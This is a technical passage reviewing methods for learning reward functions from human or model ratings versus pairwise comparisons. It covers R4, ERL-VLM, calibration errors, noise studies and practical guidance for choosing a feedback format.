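$$\log\frac{Q(i+1)}{Q(i)} = k\,(B_{i+2} - B_i)(\tilde R - B_{i+1}).$$

As the return rises, each class's probability grows without limit relative to that of the class below it, and the top class has no class above to overtake it. A weaker form of the criticism by Kharyal and colleagues still holds. The loss pulls clips with the same rating together, even when their true returns differ. It pulls them towards the inside of a middle class, or towards the end of the scale in an outer class. The pull is weak for clips already well inside their class. For a "good" clip, moving from 0.85 to 1 lowers the loss by only 0.04.

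With two classes, the method is ordinary logistic regression on the rescaled return. With more classes, it has the form of the many-facet Rasch model, with class boundaries as thresholds, except that the slope is steeper between wide classes than between narrow ones.

The same $k$ therefore implies less accurate ratings on a longer scale. If $n$ classes are equally wide, a clip in the middle of its class has log-odds of $k/n^2$ against each neighbouring class. With $k = 30$, the model gives such a clip a 93% chance of getting the right rating on a three-point scale, but only 52% in the middle of a six-point scale. Rose and colleagues interpret $k$ as the user's confidence, but if a rater stays equally accurate on a longer scale, $k$ should grow with the square of the number of points. Keeping $k$ fixed may be one reason why results with this method depend so much on the number of classes.

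*Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings* keeps $k$ at 30 for scales of two to six points and proposes a different change. Cross-entropy does account for the order of the classes in this method, contrary to the paper's objection, because the classes lie in order along the return. In the example, the loss for a "good" clip is 4.2 if the model places it at 0.5, in the neighbouring class, and 16.8 if the model places it at 0.1, two classes away.

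The proposed remedy is to add a second loss, the squared difference between the predicted return and a target that depends on the rating. Training also learns how much weight each loss deserves. The target for a clip of $T$ steps with rating $y$ is

$$\log(1 + 0.5\,T\,y),$$

which compresses high ratings to keep training stable. For a clip of 50 steps, the first point on the scale is worth about 3.3 and the fifth only about 0.2. The method thus bends the scale itself, in the opposite direction to rater 3, and nothing in the ratings justifies this particular bend.

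Even so, it beat the original method on six simulated tasks, in ten runs for each setting, with 2,000 simulated ratings. The second loss may help because it gives the raw return a fixed zero, which rescaling removes. The simulated rater made no mistakes, so the experiments don't show whether the combination helps with human ratings.

### Ratings as ranks

Kharyal and colleagues avoid boundaries altogether. Their method, R4 ("Ranked Return Regression for RL"), draws one trajectory at random from each rating class and ranks these trajectories by predicted return. It then compares the ranks with the ratings, numbered from 0 to $n - 1$:

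$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=0}^{n-1} \big(\hat R(\tau_i) - c(\tau_i)\big)^2,$$

where $\hat R$ is the rank and $c$ the rating class. If three trajectories have ratings of 1, 2 and 0 but ranks of 0, 2 and 1, the loss is (1 + 0 + 1)/3, or about 0.67. If the ranks match the ratings, it is zero.

A small change in a return usually leaves ordinary ranks unchanged, so training a neural network on them gives no information about which way to adjust it. R4 therefore uses *soft ranks*, which change smoothly with the returns. In an example from the paper, returns of 3.2, 1.0 and 4.5 have ordinary ranks of 1, 0 and 2 and soft ranks of 1.5, 0.7 and 2.5. The researchers repeat the draw 64 times for each update to get a steadier signal.

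Rater 3's uneven spacing has no effect on this loss, because the ratings 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10 become classes 0 to 4. Severity has no effect either, as long as one person rates everything by the same standard.

Kharyal and colleagues prove that a reward function minimizes the loss if and only if it gives every trajectory a higher return than every trajectory in a lower class. The true reward function is therefore always among the solutions, and no other method could narrow them down further without extra assumptions. The proof assumes that the reward model can represent the true reward and that the soft ranks equal the ordinary ones. A second version tolerates rank errors of up to about 0.45 with three classes and 0.31 with ten. The soft ranks in the example have larger errors, but the researchers show that a suitable setting gives exact ranks in most cases.

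The theorem guarantees only the order of the returns. Returns of 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 for A to F satisfy it, and so do returns of 0, 0.1, 1, 2, 5 and 10, which would bring back rater 3's wrong choice between policies. R4's loss is the same for both sets. In practice, shared steps and the way networks learn will favour some solutions over others, but we can't tell which from the theorem.

The proof also requires ratings without errors. Pooling the ratings of raters 1 and 2 violates this if rater 2 rates A (a 5) and rater 1 rates C (a 4). A is then in a higher class than C despite its lower return, so the true reward function no longer minimises the loss and the theorem excludes it. Assigning raters at random corrects the order on average. If each rater is equally likely to rate each attempt, the mean ratings are 2.5 for A and 5.5 for C, and R4 tolerates errors that don't change the order of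 the mean ratings.

### How R4 performs

In the simplest simulations, R4 and White and colleagues' method trained on the same fixed set of ratings, with equal numbers in each class. R4 did better on three tasks, with five runs each. The paper gives p-values below 0.03 for all three, but its detailed results for Reacher, in which a simulated arm has to touch a target, show 0.04 for the final return and 0.053 for the whole learning curve.

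The researchers then collected simulated ratings during training on six harder tasks. The p-values here are for the whole learning curve, and with four rival methods per task the researchers required a value below 0.0125:

| Task | Final return, R4 | Final return, White and colleagues' method | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walking | 737 | 77 | below 0.001 |
| Walker, standing | 594 | 239 | 0.020 |
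| Cheetah, running | 748 | 111 | 0.003 |
| Quadruped, walking | 501 | 438 | 0.217 |
| Quadruped, running | 451 | 467 | 0.493 |
| Humanoid, standing | 537 | 5 | 0.006 |

So R4 was clearly better on three tasks. The paper also reports p-values for the final returns, but several are too small to come from only five runs per method. The researchers probably counted many episodes from the same run as separate observations. R4 also used its own rules to choose clips and collected more ratings early in training, so the loss may not explain the whole difference.

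Kharyal and colleagues also tested both methods with wrong ratings. In a task where the two methods did about equally well without errors, they moved the ratings of some trajectories up or down by one class at random. R4 did about as well with 80% of the trajectories changed as the other method did with 10%. This is impressive, but R4 can average out errors that go up and down equally often. The test didn't cover errors that go in one direction, such as those of a rater who grows stricter during training.

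The more important test used ratings from the eight people in the user study, who each gave 100 ratings per task on scales with 4 to 12 points. Seven rated the Reacher and six rated the Hopper. On the Hopper, agents trained with R4 reached an average return of 1,410, compared with 724 for White and colleagues' method. On the Reacher, where returns are negative, they reached −28, compared with −45. All four statistical tests, which compared final returns and learning curves, gave p-values below 0.006. R4 did only slightly worse with these ratings than with simulated ones.

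This is good evidence that R4 can learn from one person's uneven and inconsistent ratings, though most of the eight people worked in computing and the random order of the clips kept the context fairly steady. The study also doesn't show why R4 did better. R4 samples all classes equally often, while White and colleagues' method samples all clips equally often, and this difference may matter because people's ratings were very uneven. A version of their method with balanced sampling would have been a fairer comparison.

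### When most ratings are the same

Early in training, nearly every clip is bad. If 2% of the ratings are "good", 27% of random batches of 64 clips contain no "good" clip. Methods that set the boundaries separately for each batch, as Rose and colleagues describe, then have no data for setting where "good" begins. Rescaling within a batch also makes a clip's score depend on the other clips in the batch. A clip with a predicted return of 3 is rescaled to 1 in a batch with returns from 0 to 3, but to 0.3 in a batch with returns from 0 to 10.

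*Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* found that reward models trained on such uneven data tended to predict the most common class for every clip. Its method, ERL-VLM, gives rare classes more weight in the loss and uses *stratified sampling*, which puts clips from every class into every batch.

Balancing magnifies the effect of rating mistakes when a class is very small. In the study by Kharyal and colleagues, some people put only one trajectory into a class. R4 then uses that trajectory in every draw, while one of 40 trajectories in a large class appears in only one draw in 40. A mistake in the single rating therefore distorts the reward model 40 times as much as a mistake in the large class, so it makes sense to show the rater such trajectories again, or to merge tiny classes with their neighbours before fitting.

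Another option is to choose clips that will spread the ratings more evenly. Liu and colleagues divide new trajectories into groups by predicted return and ask the rater to score a trajectory from each group. Kharyal and colleagues draw a third of their clips from the 30% of recent trajectories with the highest predicted returns. Both methods rely on the reward model's predictions, so a good trajectory whose predicted return is too low is less likely to reach the rater as a candidate for a high rating.

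*Human-Inspired Multi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, White and colleagues, 2025) uses the many low ratings instead. Besides learning a reward, its method pushes the policy away from the behaviour in every class except the highest, and most strongly from the lowest. The printed formula has the opposite sign, presumably by mistake, and would pull the policy towards low-rated behaviour. In simulations, the method did better than the original method. But a rater's severity now affects the policy directly. If a strict rater never gives the top mark, the method pushes the agent away from everything it has done, including its best attempts.

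### Ratings from machines

ERL-VLM gets its ratings from the vision-language model Gemini 1.5 Pro, which first describes what it sees and then chooses a rating such as "bad", "average" or "good". To limit the damage from wrong ratings, the method replaces cross-entropy with the *mean absolute error*. If $Q$ is the probability that the reward model gives to the class the rater chose, the two losses for one clip are

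$$-\log Q \qquad \text{and} \qquad 2(1 - Q).$$

Cross-entropy grows without limit as $Q$ approaches zero, while the mean absolute error never exceeds 2. The difference matters most for ratings that contradict the reward model. With $Q = 0.001$, cross-entropy produces a correction close to its maximum, and the mean absolute error produces almost none. Training with the mean absolute error therefore largely ignores a rating to which the current model assigns a very low probability. This is useful if the rating is wrong, but training also largely ignores a correct high rating when the agent has done something new and good that the reward model badly underrates.

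The changes helped on three simulated robot-arm tasks, with three runs for each variant, and the new loss helped most. Another common remedy, *label smoothing*, did not help. It assumes that a fixed share of the ratings is wrong (10% in this test) and spreads that share over all classes. On a real robot, an agent trained with ERL-VLM opened a drawer in 60% of attempts, compared with 37% for one rewarded only at the end of each demonstration and 23% for one that imitated the demonstrations.

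These results are weak evidence about ratings of trajectories. In the robot-arm tasks, the model rated single images, so no rating had to be divided among steps. In simulated household tasks, it saw a sequence of images but rated each step separately. The RoboReward models (Lee and colleagues, 2026) do rate whole attempts.

A model that rates each clip in a separate query doesn't see earlier clips, so its ratings aren't affected by fatigue or by adjusting to better behaviour. Its mistakes can still be systematic. In one test, Gemini rated recordings of successful attempts ten times. Its "good" and "bad" ratings correctly reflected whether the task was complete at that moment 90% of the time for sweeping a puck into a hole, 67% for getting a ball into a goal and 65% for opening a drawer. These figures varied little between repetitions.

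The paper takes this stability as a sign that the inconsistencies are minor and that the new loss can handle them. But if about a third of the ratings are wrong in every repetition, many of the errors are probably the same each time. A reward model can learn repeated errors as easily as correct ratings, and once it has, the mean absolute error limits how much an occasional correct rating can change them.

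### Which errors reach the reward

All of these methods assume that a rating means the same thing whenever the rater gives it, so none of them corrects drift or the influence of earlier clips unless someone adds a term for it. The choice of method matters for most other calibration errors. In this table, "severity" refers to the severity of a single rater.

| Method | Errors it absorbs | Errors it passes into the reward |
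|---|---|---|
| Least squares | Random errors that average zero | Bent scale; severity, unless the fit can separate out a constant |
| Scores turned into comparisons | Severity; most of a bent scale | Differences between pooled raters |
| Cumulative-link model | Severity; bent scale; random errors | Differences between pooled raters, unless each has separate thresholds |
| White and colleagues' method | Severity; bent scale | Differences between pooled raters; many random errors |
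| R4 | Severity; bent scale; random errors that keep the average order | Differences between pooled raters, unless assignment is random; slips in very small classes |
| ERL-VLM | Severity; bent scale; isolated wrong ratings | Errors that the rater repeats |

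## When to use ratings, comparisons or both

Comparisons have no scale to calibrate, so they avoid drift and differences in severity between raters. Suppose a rater becomes two points stricter during a session. Attempt D gets a 6 in the first hour, and a better attempt, E, also gets a 6 in the second hour. If they appear side by side, the same rater picks E in either hour, and so does a more lenient colleague.

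White and colleagues argue for ratings instead. Comparisons don't record how good the clips are or how much better one is than the other, so an agent can settle into mediocre behaviour while nothing in the data shows how far it is from the goal. If two clips look equally good, a forced choice between them is a guess. A rating should also be quicker, because the rater watches one video instead of two.

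### Twenty people who tried both

White and colleagues had 20 people spend 30 minutes giving ratings and 30 minutes making comparisons, in random order. Seven trained the Cheetah to run, seven trained the Swimmer (a simulated swimming robot), and six taught the Hopper to do a backflip. The clips lasted one to two seconds, and the rating scale had only two points.

Participants gave 14.03 ratings a minute but made only 8.7 comparisons, so a rating took about 4.3 seconds and a comparison 6.9. On the Cheetah, comparisons took more than twice as long as ratings, mainly because the two clips often looked very similar. People found ratings less demanding and less discouraging, and felt they had done the task better with them, although they liked both methods equally. (One participant preferred comparisons because they were more of a challenge.)

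Ratings can be faster to collect than comparisons but provide less information. Each answer here carries at most one bit, so ratings provide at most 14 bits a minute and comparisons at most 8.7. But early in training, almost every clip is bad. If fewer than about 15% of clips get the rarer of the two ratings, ratings provide less than 8.7 bits a minute, while comparisons between random pairs can still split evenly.

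Agents trained on ratings did about as well as agents trained on comparisons, or better. On the Cheetah the averages were similar, partly because one participant's ratings produced an agent with a final reward below −10, while most other runs ended above 20. Ratings had their clearest lead in a second analysis of only the three best participants on each task, which White and colleagues added after seeing that some people had done very badly. If they picked the best three separately for each method, the analysis favours the method with more variable results, because the best three of seven normally distributed results lie on average 0.8 standard deviations above the mean.

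The backflip had no reward function to measure success, so White and colleagues watched videos of the best policies and judged that the one trained on ratings came closer to the backflip they wanted. One of the researchers also tried both methods on the Cheetah and the Swimmer and got better results with ratings, but in a single run each.

The study is decent evidence that ratings are quicker and less tiring, and weaker evidence that they train better agents. It tested only a two-point scale, so each rater had just one boundary to keep consistent, and it didn't pool ratings from different people. Calibration therefore had little chance to cause problems.

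White and colleagues simulated equal numbers of ratings and comparisons, all free of errors. Ratings did better on the Walker with five or six classes and on the Quadruped with two or three. Kharyal and colleagues also used simulated raters with fixed standards to test R4 against comparison methods.

### Adding random noise to both

Metz and colleagues tested what happens when the simulated person makes mistakes. They added random errors to ratings from 1 to 10, keeping the ratings within that range. For comparisons, they added random errors to the two returns and reversed the answer if this changed which return was higher, so pairs with similar returns were reversed most often.

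As the noise increased, the rewards learned from both kinds of feedback correlated less with the true reward. Agents often learned surprisingly well anyway, and moderate noise sometimes helped. The results vary by task. The paper's main text presents the Cheetah as sensitive to noise, but the appendix lists it among the more robust tasks. Metz and colleagues conclude that comparisons aren't generally better, which seems fair for errors of this kind.

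But the simulations tested random noise, not miscalibration. The closest effect to miscalibration came from keeping the noisy ratings within the scale. With a standard deviation of 5 points, a rating that should be 10 averages about 6.5, and one that should be 1 averages about 4.5. This compresses the scale in the same way for every clip, so the average order stays the same. A rater who grows stricter as the agent improves can rate a better clip below a worse one. The simulations didn't include such a rater, so they don't test the main reason for choosing comparisons.

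### When comparing beats scoring

It may seem that scores must be at least as informative as comparisons, since anyone can turn two scores into a comparison by checking which is higher. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, point out that this argument requires people to compare by scoring both items in their heads. They gave seven tasks to 100 online workers each, and half of the tasks' versions asked for numbers while the other half asked for comparisons. They then turned the numbers into comparisons and counted the errors:

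| Task | Errors, comparing | Errors, scoring | Median time, comparing | Median time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitches of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Relevance of images to a search | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |
| Quality of product taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
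| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |

Comparing was more accurate every time, but its lead was small for images and taglines. Those tasks are probably the most like judging a robot, because they ask for an opinion. They have no correct answers, so "errors" there means disagreement between people. Comparing was also faster, whereas White and colleagues found it slower. When they weren't comparing, these workers had to come up with a number, such as a distance in miles, while White and colleagues' participants only had to choose between good and bad. The times cover whole tasks, so they don't show how long one answer took.

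A comparison can be more accurate and still be less informative, because it carries only one bit. To weigh the two effects, Shah and colleagues assume that each of $d$ items has a true quality between $-B$ and $B$. A score is the quality plus a random error with standard deviation $\sigma_c$. A comparison depends on the difference between two qualities plus a random error with standard deviation $\sigma_o$. If people give $n$ scores, spread evenly over the items, the average squared error of the estimated qualities is

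$$\frac{d\,\sigma_c^2}{n}.$$

If they instead make $n$ comparisons, spread evenly over all pairs, the smallest error that any method can guarantee lies between

$$0.0008\,\kappa\,\frac{d\,\sigma_o^2}{n} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{5}{\kappa^2}\,\frac{d\,\sigma_o^2}{n}, \qquad \kappa = \Phi\!\left(\tfrac{2B}{\sigma_o}\right)\left(1-\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{2B}{\sigma_o}\right)\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Both errors shrink in proportion to $d/n$, so collecting more answers doesn't change which method is better. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) likewise concludes that the choice depends only on the two noise levels and the range of qualities.

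The theorem hardly helps to locate the threshold, though. On a scale from 0 to 10, $B$ is 5, so scores must have random errors of more than about 165 points before the formula guarantees that comparing is better, and $\sigma_c$ must be less than 1.5% of $\sigma_o$ before it guarantees that scoring is better. Practically every real rater falls between these limits. Shah and colleagues more usefully advise trying both methods on a few items with known answers and measuring the noise.

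A simpler case gives a better idea of the trade-off. Suppose we want to know how many points apart two clips are. Ratings have a random error of 1.4 points, as in the button study by Yu and colleagues, and the person does compare by rating both clips mentally, which makes $\sigma_o$ about 2. At White and colleagues' pace, 161 ratings take as long as 100 comparisons. The standard errors of the estimated difference are:

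| True difference | 100 comparisons | 100 ratings | 161 ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| 2 points | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| 4 points | 0.55 | 0.28 | 0.22 |

In practice, a reward model pools answers about many similar clips, rather than 100 answers about the same two. Comparisons work best on clips of nearly equal quality. For clips 4 points apart, the person picks the better one 98% of the time, which does little to distinguish a gap of 4 points from a gap of 6. If people compare twice as accurately as assumed here, the standard error for equal clips falls to 0.13, and matching that would take about 500 ratings. Both calculations assume errors that average zero, so they overstate the accuracy of any rater with a calibration problem.

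### What a bent scale costs

*Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2023) analyses raters with a systematic bias. It studies contextual bandits, where the agent sees a situation, takes one action and gets one reward, so there are no trajectories. The average rating is a function $\bar h(r)$ of the true reward $r$. This function can distort the scale, but a higher reward must always get a higher average rating. The main example is $\bar h(r) = r^2$ for rewards between 0 and 1, a curve much like rater 3's.

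The learner averages the ratings of each action, subtracts a penalty for actions with few ratings, and picks the action with the highest result. Squaring the rewards makes the best action hard to identify when rewards are low. Actions with rewards of 0 and 0.1 get average ratings of 0 and 0.01, and detecting such a small gap takes many ratings. Even if the data cover every action equally, the learner's shortfall in reward can shrink as slowly as $1/n^{1/4}$. With comparisons that follow the Bradley-Terry model, it shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt n$. Reducing the shortfall to a tenth takes 100 times as many comparisons, but can take 10,000 times as many ratings.

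Uneven data can be worse, because a few very inaccurate ratings of a rare action can mislead a learner that knows the size of the rating noise but not its shape. Ji and colleagues construct a case in which the shortfall never disappears.

These results depend on the assumption that the bias affects only ratings. If people perceive quality through the same curve when they compare, the actions with rewards of 0 and 0.1 look 0.01 apart, and the better one wins only 50.25% of the time. For a choice between two actions with such comparisons, Ji and colleagues prove that

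$$\frac{n_{\text{rate}}}{n_{\text{pref}}} < 0.25\,\sigma^2,$$

where $n_{\text{rate}}$ and $n_{\text{pref}}$ are the numbers of ratings and comparisons needed to find the better one, and $\sigma$ measures the rating noise. On a scale from 0 to 1, the noise of the button study is about 0.14, so ratings would need less than a hundredth as many answers.

That result is unrealistic because it depends on another assumption. With rewards between 0 and 1, under the Bradley-Terry formula, people would prefer the best possible action to the worst only 73% of the time. Real people do much better than that on easy pairs, so neither theorem settles which method is better in practice. Ji and colleagues infer from the success of comparisons that people must be less biased when they compare, but they didn't measure this.

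A bent scale probably does more harm with trajectories than the first result suggests. In a bandit with fixed rewards, it slows the learner down but doesn't change which action is best. But when a policy's attempts vary in quality, a bent scale can change which policy looks best, as it did in rater 3's ratings.

### Ratings and preferences for written answers

Developers of language models face the same choice when they collect judgements of written answers. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected ratings from 1 to 7 and separate comparisons of the same answers. In 500 human comparisons, the two kinds of feedback led to different verdicts 59% of the time:

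| Result | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Same verdict | 40.6% |
| A tie by one method, a preference by the other | 45.0% |
| Opposite preferences | 14.2% |

Much of this disagreement may be ordinary, because ratings and comparisons agree about as well as different people's comparisons agree with each other. Bansal and colleagues checked how well one person's comparisons matched the majority of three others, giving half a point if only one side called a tie, and found 62.7% agreement. Scoring the table in the same way gives 63.1% agreement between ratings and comparisons.

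The same paper has a more worrying finding for anyone testing which method works better. Each method did better when people evaluated the answers with that same method, although the lead for ratings was tiny. The paper trained one reward model on an AI model's ratings and another on its comparisons, and used each to pick the best of 64 answers. When people compared the chosen answers with those of a reference model, the comparison-trained reward model raised the win rate by 11.2 percentage points and the rating-trained one by 5.3. When people rated the answers instead, the comparison-trained model gained 4.3 points and the rating-trained one 5. A fair test on robots needs a measure that relies on neither ratings nor comparisons, such as whether the button lit up.

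In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), annotators saw two answers together, rated each on a five-point scale, then chose one and said how strongly they preferred it. The difference in ratings correlated with the preference at 0.90. This is far better agreement than Bansal and colleagues found, probably because annotators could see both answers while rating and the researchers averaged several people's judgements. But in 45.5% of pairs with equal ratings, the annotators still consistently preferred one answer, so the comparisons contained distinctions too fine for the scale.

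Comparing may have biased people towards the second answer, which they preferred in 41.6% of cases, against 36.5% for the first. The second answers may have been better, since they also got higher ratings slightly more often, but it still makes sense to randomise the position of clips in any comparison.

Wang and colleagues then trained reward models on both kinds of data and tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs of answers in which one is known to be better:

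| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| Ratings only | 93.0 |
| Comparisons only, ignoring strength | 91.5 |
| Comparisons only, weighted by strength | 92.7 |
| Ratings first, then comparisons weighted by strength | 93.7 |

Ratings and comparisons did about equally well once the comparisons included strength of preference. Combining them gained only 0.7 points over ratings alone, and gave no improvement when the comparisons weren't weighted by strength of preference. The test consists of comparisons, so it doesn't measure the main advantage of the rating model, which is that its scores have a fixed meaning (4 is perfectly helpful, 0 is not helpful). The best comparison-trained model gave scores from −33.5 to 2.7, which can only be used to compare answers to the same question.

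### Comparing on a slider

A graded comparison also records strength of preference. The slider that Wilde and colleagues used for this ran from −1 (strongly prefer one trajectory) to 1 (strongly prefer the other). They assume that a person without random errors sets it to

$$\psi = \frac{G(P) - G(Q)}{\alpha\,\delta},$$

cut off at −1 and 1, where $G(P)$ and $G(Q)$ are the returns of the two trajectories and $\delta$ is the largest possible difference between any two trajectories. The number $\alpha$ describes how readily the person uses the ends of the slider. For attempts D and F, which are 4 points apart on a range of 10, someone with $\alpha = 1$ moves the slider to 0.4 and someone with $\alpha = 0.5$ moves it to 0.8. The method estimates $\alpha$ together with the reward.

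A comparison slider needs some calibration, but much less than a rating scale. A rater's severity cancels out because it affects both trajectories equally, so only the meaning of a "strong" preference has to stay the same. But the slider doesn't record whether both trajectories are bad.

In simulated driving, the slider led to better reward estimates than a choice between "A", "B" and "about equal". Two groups, of 18 and 14 people, then taught a robot arm to serve a drink, with ten questions for each method. Rewards learned from slider answers predicted ten further slider answers significantly better than rewards learned from choices. That test somewhat favors the slider, since it uses the same format as the training data. People didn't like the trajectory learned from slider answers significantly more than the one learned from choices, and they found the slider harder to use and no more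 expressive. Pilot trials suggested that people's slider answers had a random error of 0.35, much higher than the 0.1 used in the main simulations.

### Ratings first, comparisons for fine distinctions

White and colleagues suggest starting with ratings, which quickly separate good behaviour from bad, and adding comparisons later to refine the reward. They didn't test this, and the best evidence for it is the small gain with written answers. But the order suits what each method does well. If 100 clips are spread evenly over a seven-point scale, they form 4,950 pairs, of which only 665 have equal ratings. The rater can then compare only those pairs, since their ratings don't show which clip is better.

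One reward model can learn from both by minimizing a combined loss,

$$L = L_{\text{rating}} + \lambda L_{\text{comparison}},$$

where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the comparisons. If the predicted returns are in rating points, the Bradley-Terry formula should multiply their difference by a factor $\beta$ estimated from the data. Without it, the formula dictates how often people pick the better of two clips a given number of points apart, whatever the real figure is.

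The comparison screen could also include a "both are bad" button. Wang and colleagues offered a similar option and left the pairs marked this way out of the training data, but a learner could instead treat each press as a low rating for both trajectories.

### Comparisons made from one person's ratings

If the ratings already exist, a researcher can turn them into comparisons by pairing ratings from the same rater, as in *PRISM-X*. The rater's standard can still drift during a session, so it makes sense to pair only ratings from the same part of the session. Splitting an hour-long session of 300 ratings into six blocks of 50 still leaves 7,350 pairs, and a standard that drifts over the hour changes little within a ten-minute block.

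Comparisons derived from ratings are worse than ones that people make directly. In Shah and colleagues' experiments, comparisons derived from scores contained more errors in all seven tasks. Wang and colleagues found in early experiments that reward models trained on comparisons derived from ratings performed relatively poorly. They suspect that people who rate answers individually don't attend to the small differences that decide a comparison. Converting ratings to comparisons is still useful when existing ratings are badly calibrated, but a project that needs only comparisons is better off collecting them directly.

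### Choosing for a particular project

1. Decide whether anyone needs an absolute standard. A project needs one if somebody has to judge when the robot is good enough to use, or if attempts can end early, because the reward's zero point then affects what the agent learns. Ratings can supply the standard. So can comparisons with a reference trajectory of known quality, since a clip that beats the reference for a 4 deserves at least a 4.
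2. Count the raters and how much each will do. With one regular rater, ratings work well if repeated references reveal any drift. With a few regular raters, add shared references and give each person separate thresholds. If many people each judge only a handful of clips, use comparisons, because nobody can estimate a person's scale from five ratings.
3. Check the spread of quality by showing a rater about 20 clips twice. If different clips usually get ratings further apart than two ratings of the same clip, ratings can separate them. Otherwise, use comparisons or a slider. The answer will change as the agent improves and its attempts become more alike.
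4. Time both methods on real clips. The advantage of ratings in White and colleagues' study may not hold for longer videos. If people need the same time to decide as they did there, a 30-second attempt takes about 33 seconds to rate. Comparing two takes 35 seconds if they play side by side, but 64 if they play one after the other.

By this procedure, the seven-point scale and shared references suit the button task, which has three regular raters, as long as most attempts fail. Once most attempts get a 5 or a 6, the raters can switch to comparing successful attempts side by side. They should still rate perhaps one attempt in ten, because comparisons between new attempts wouldn't show that all of them had become slower.
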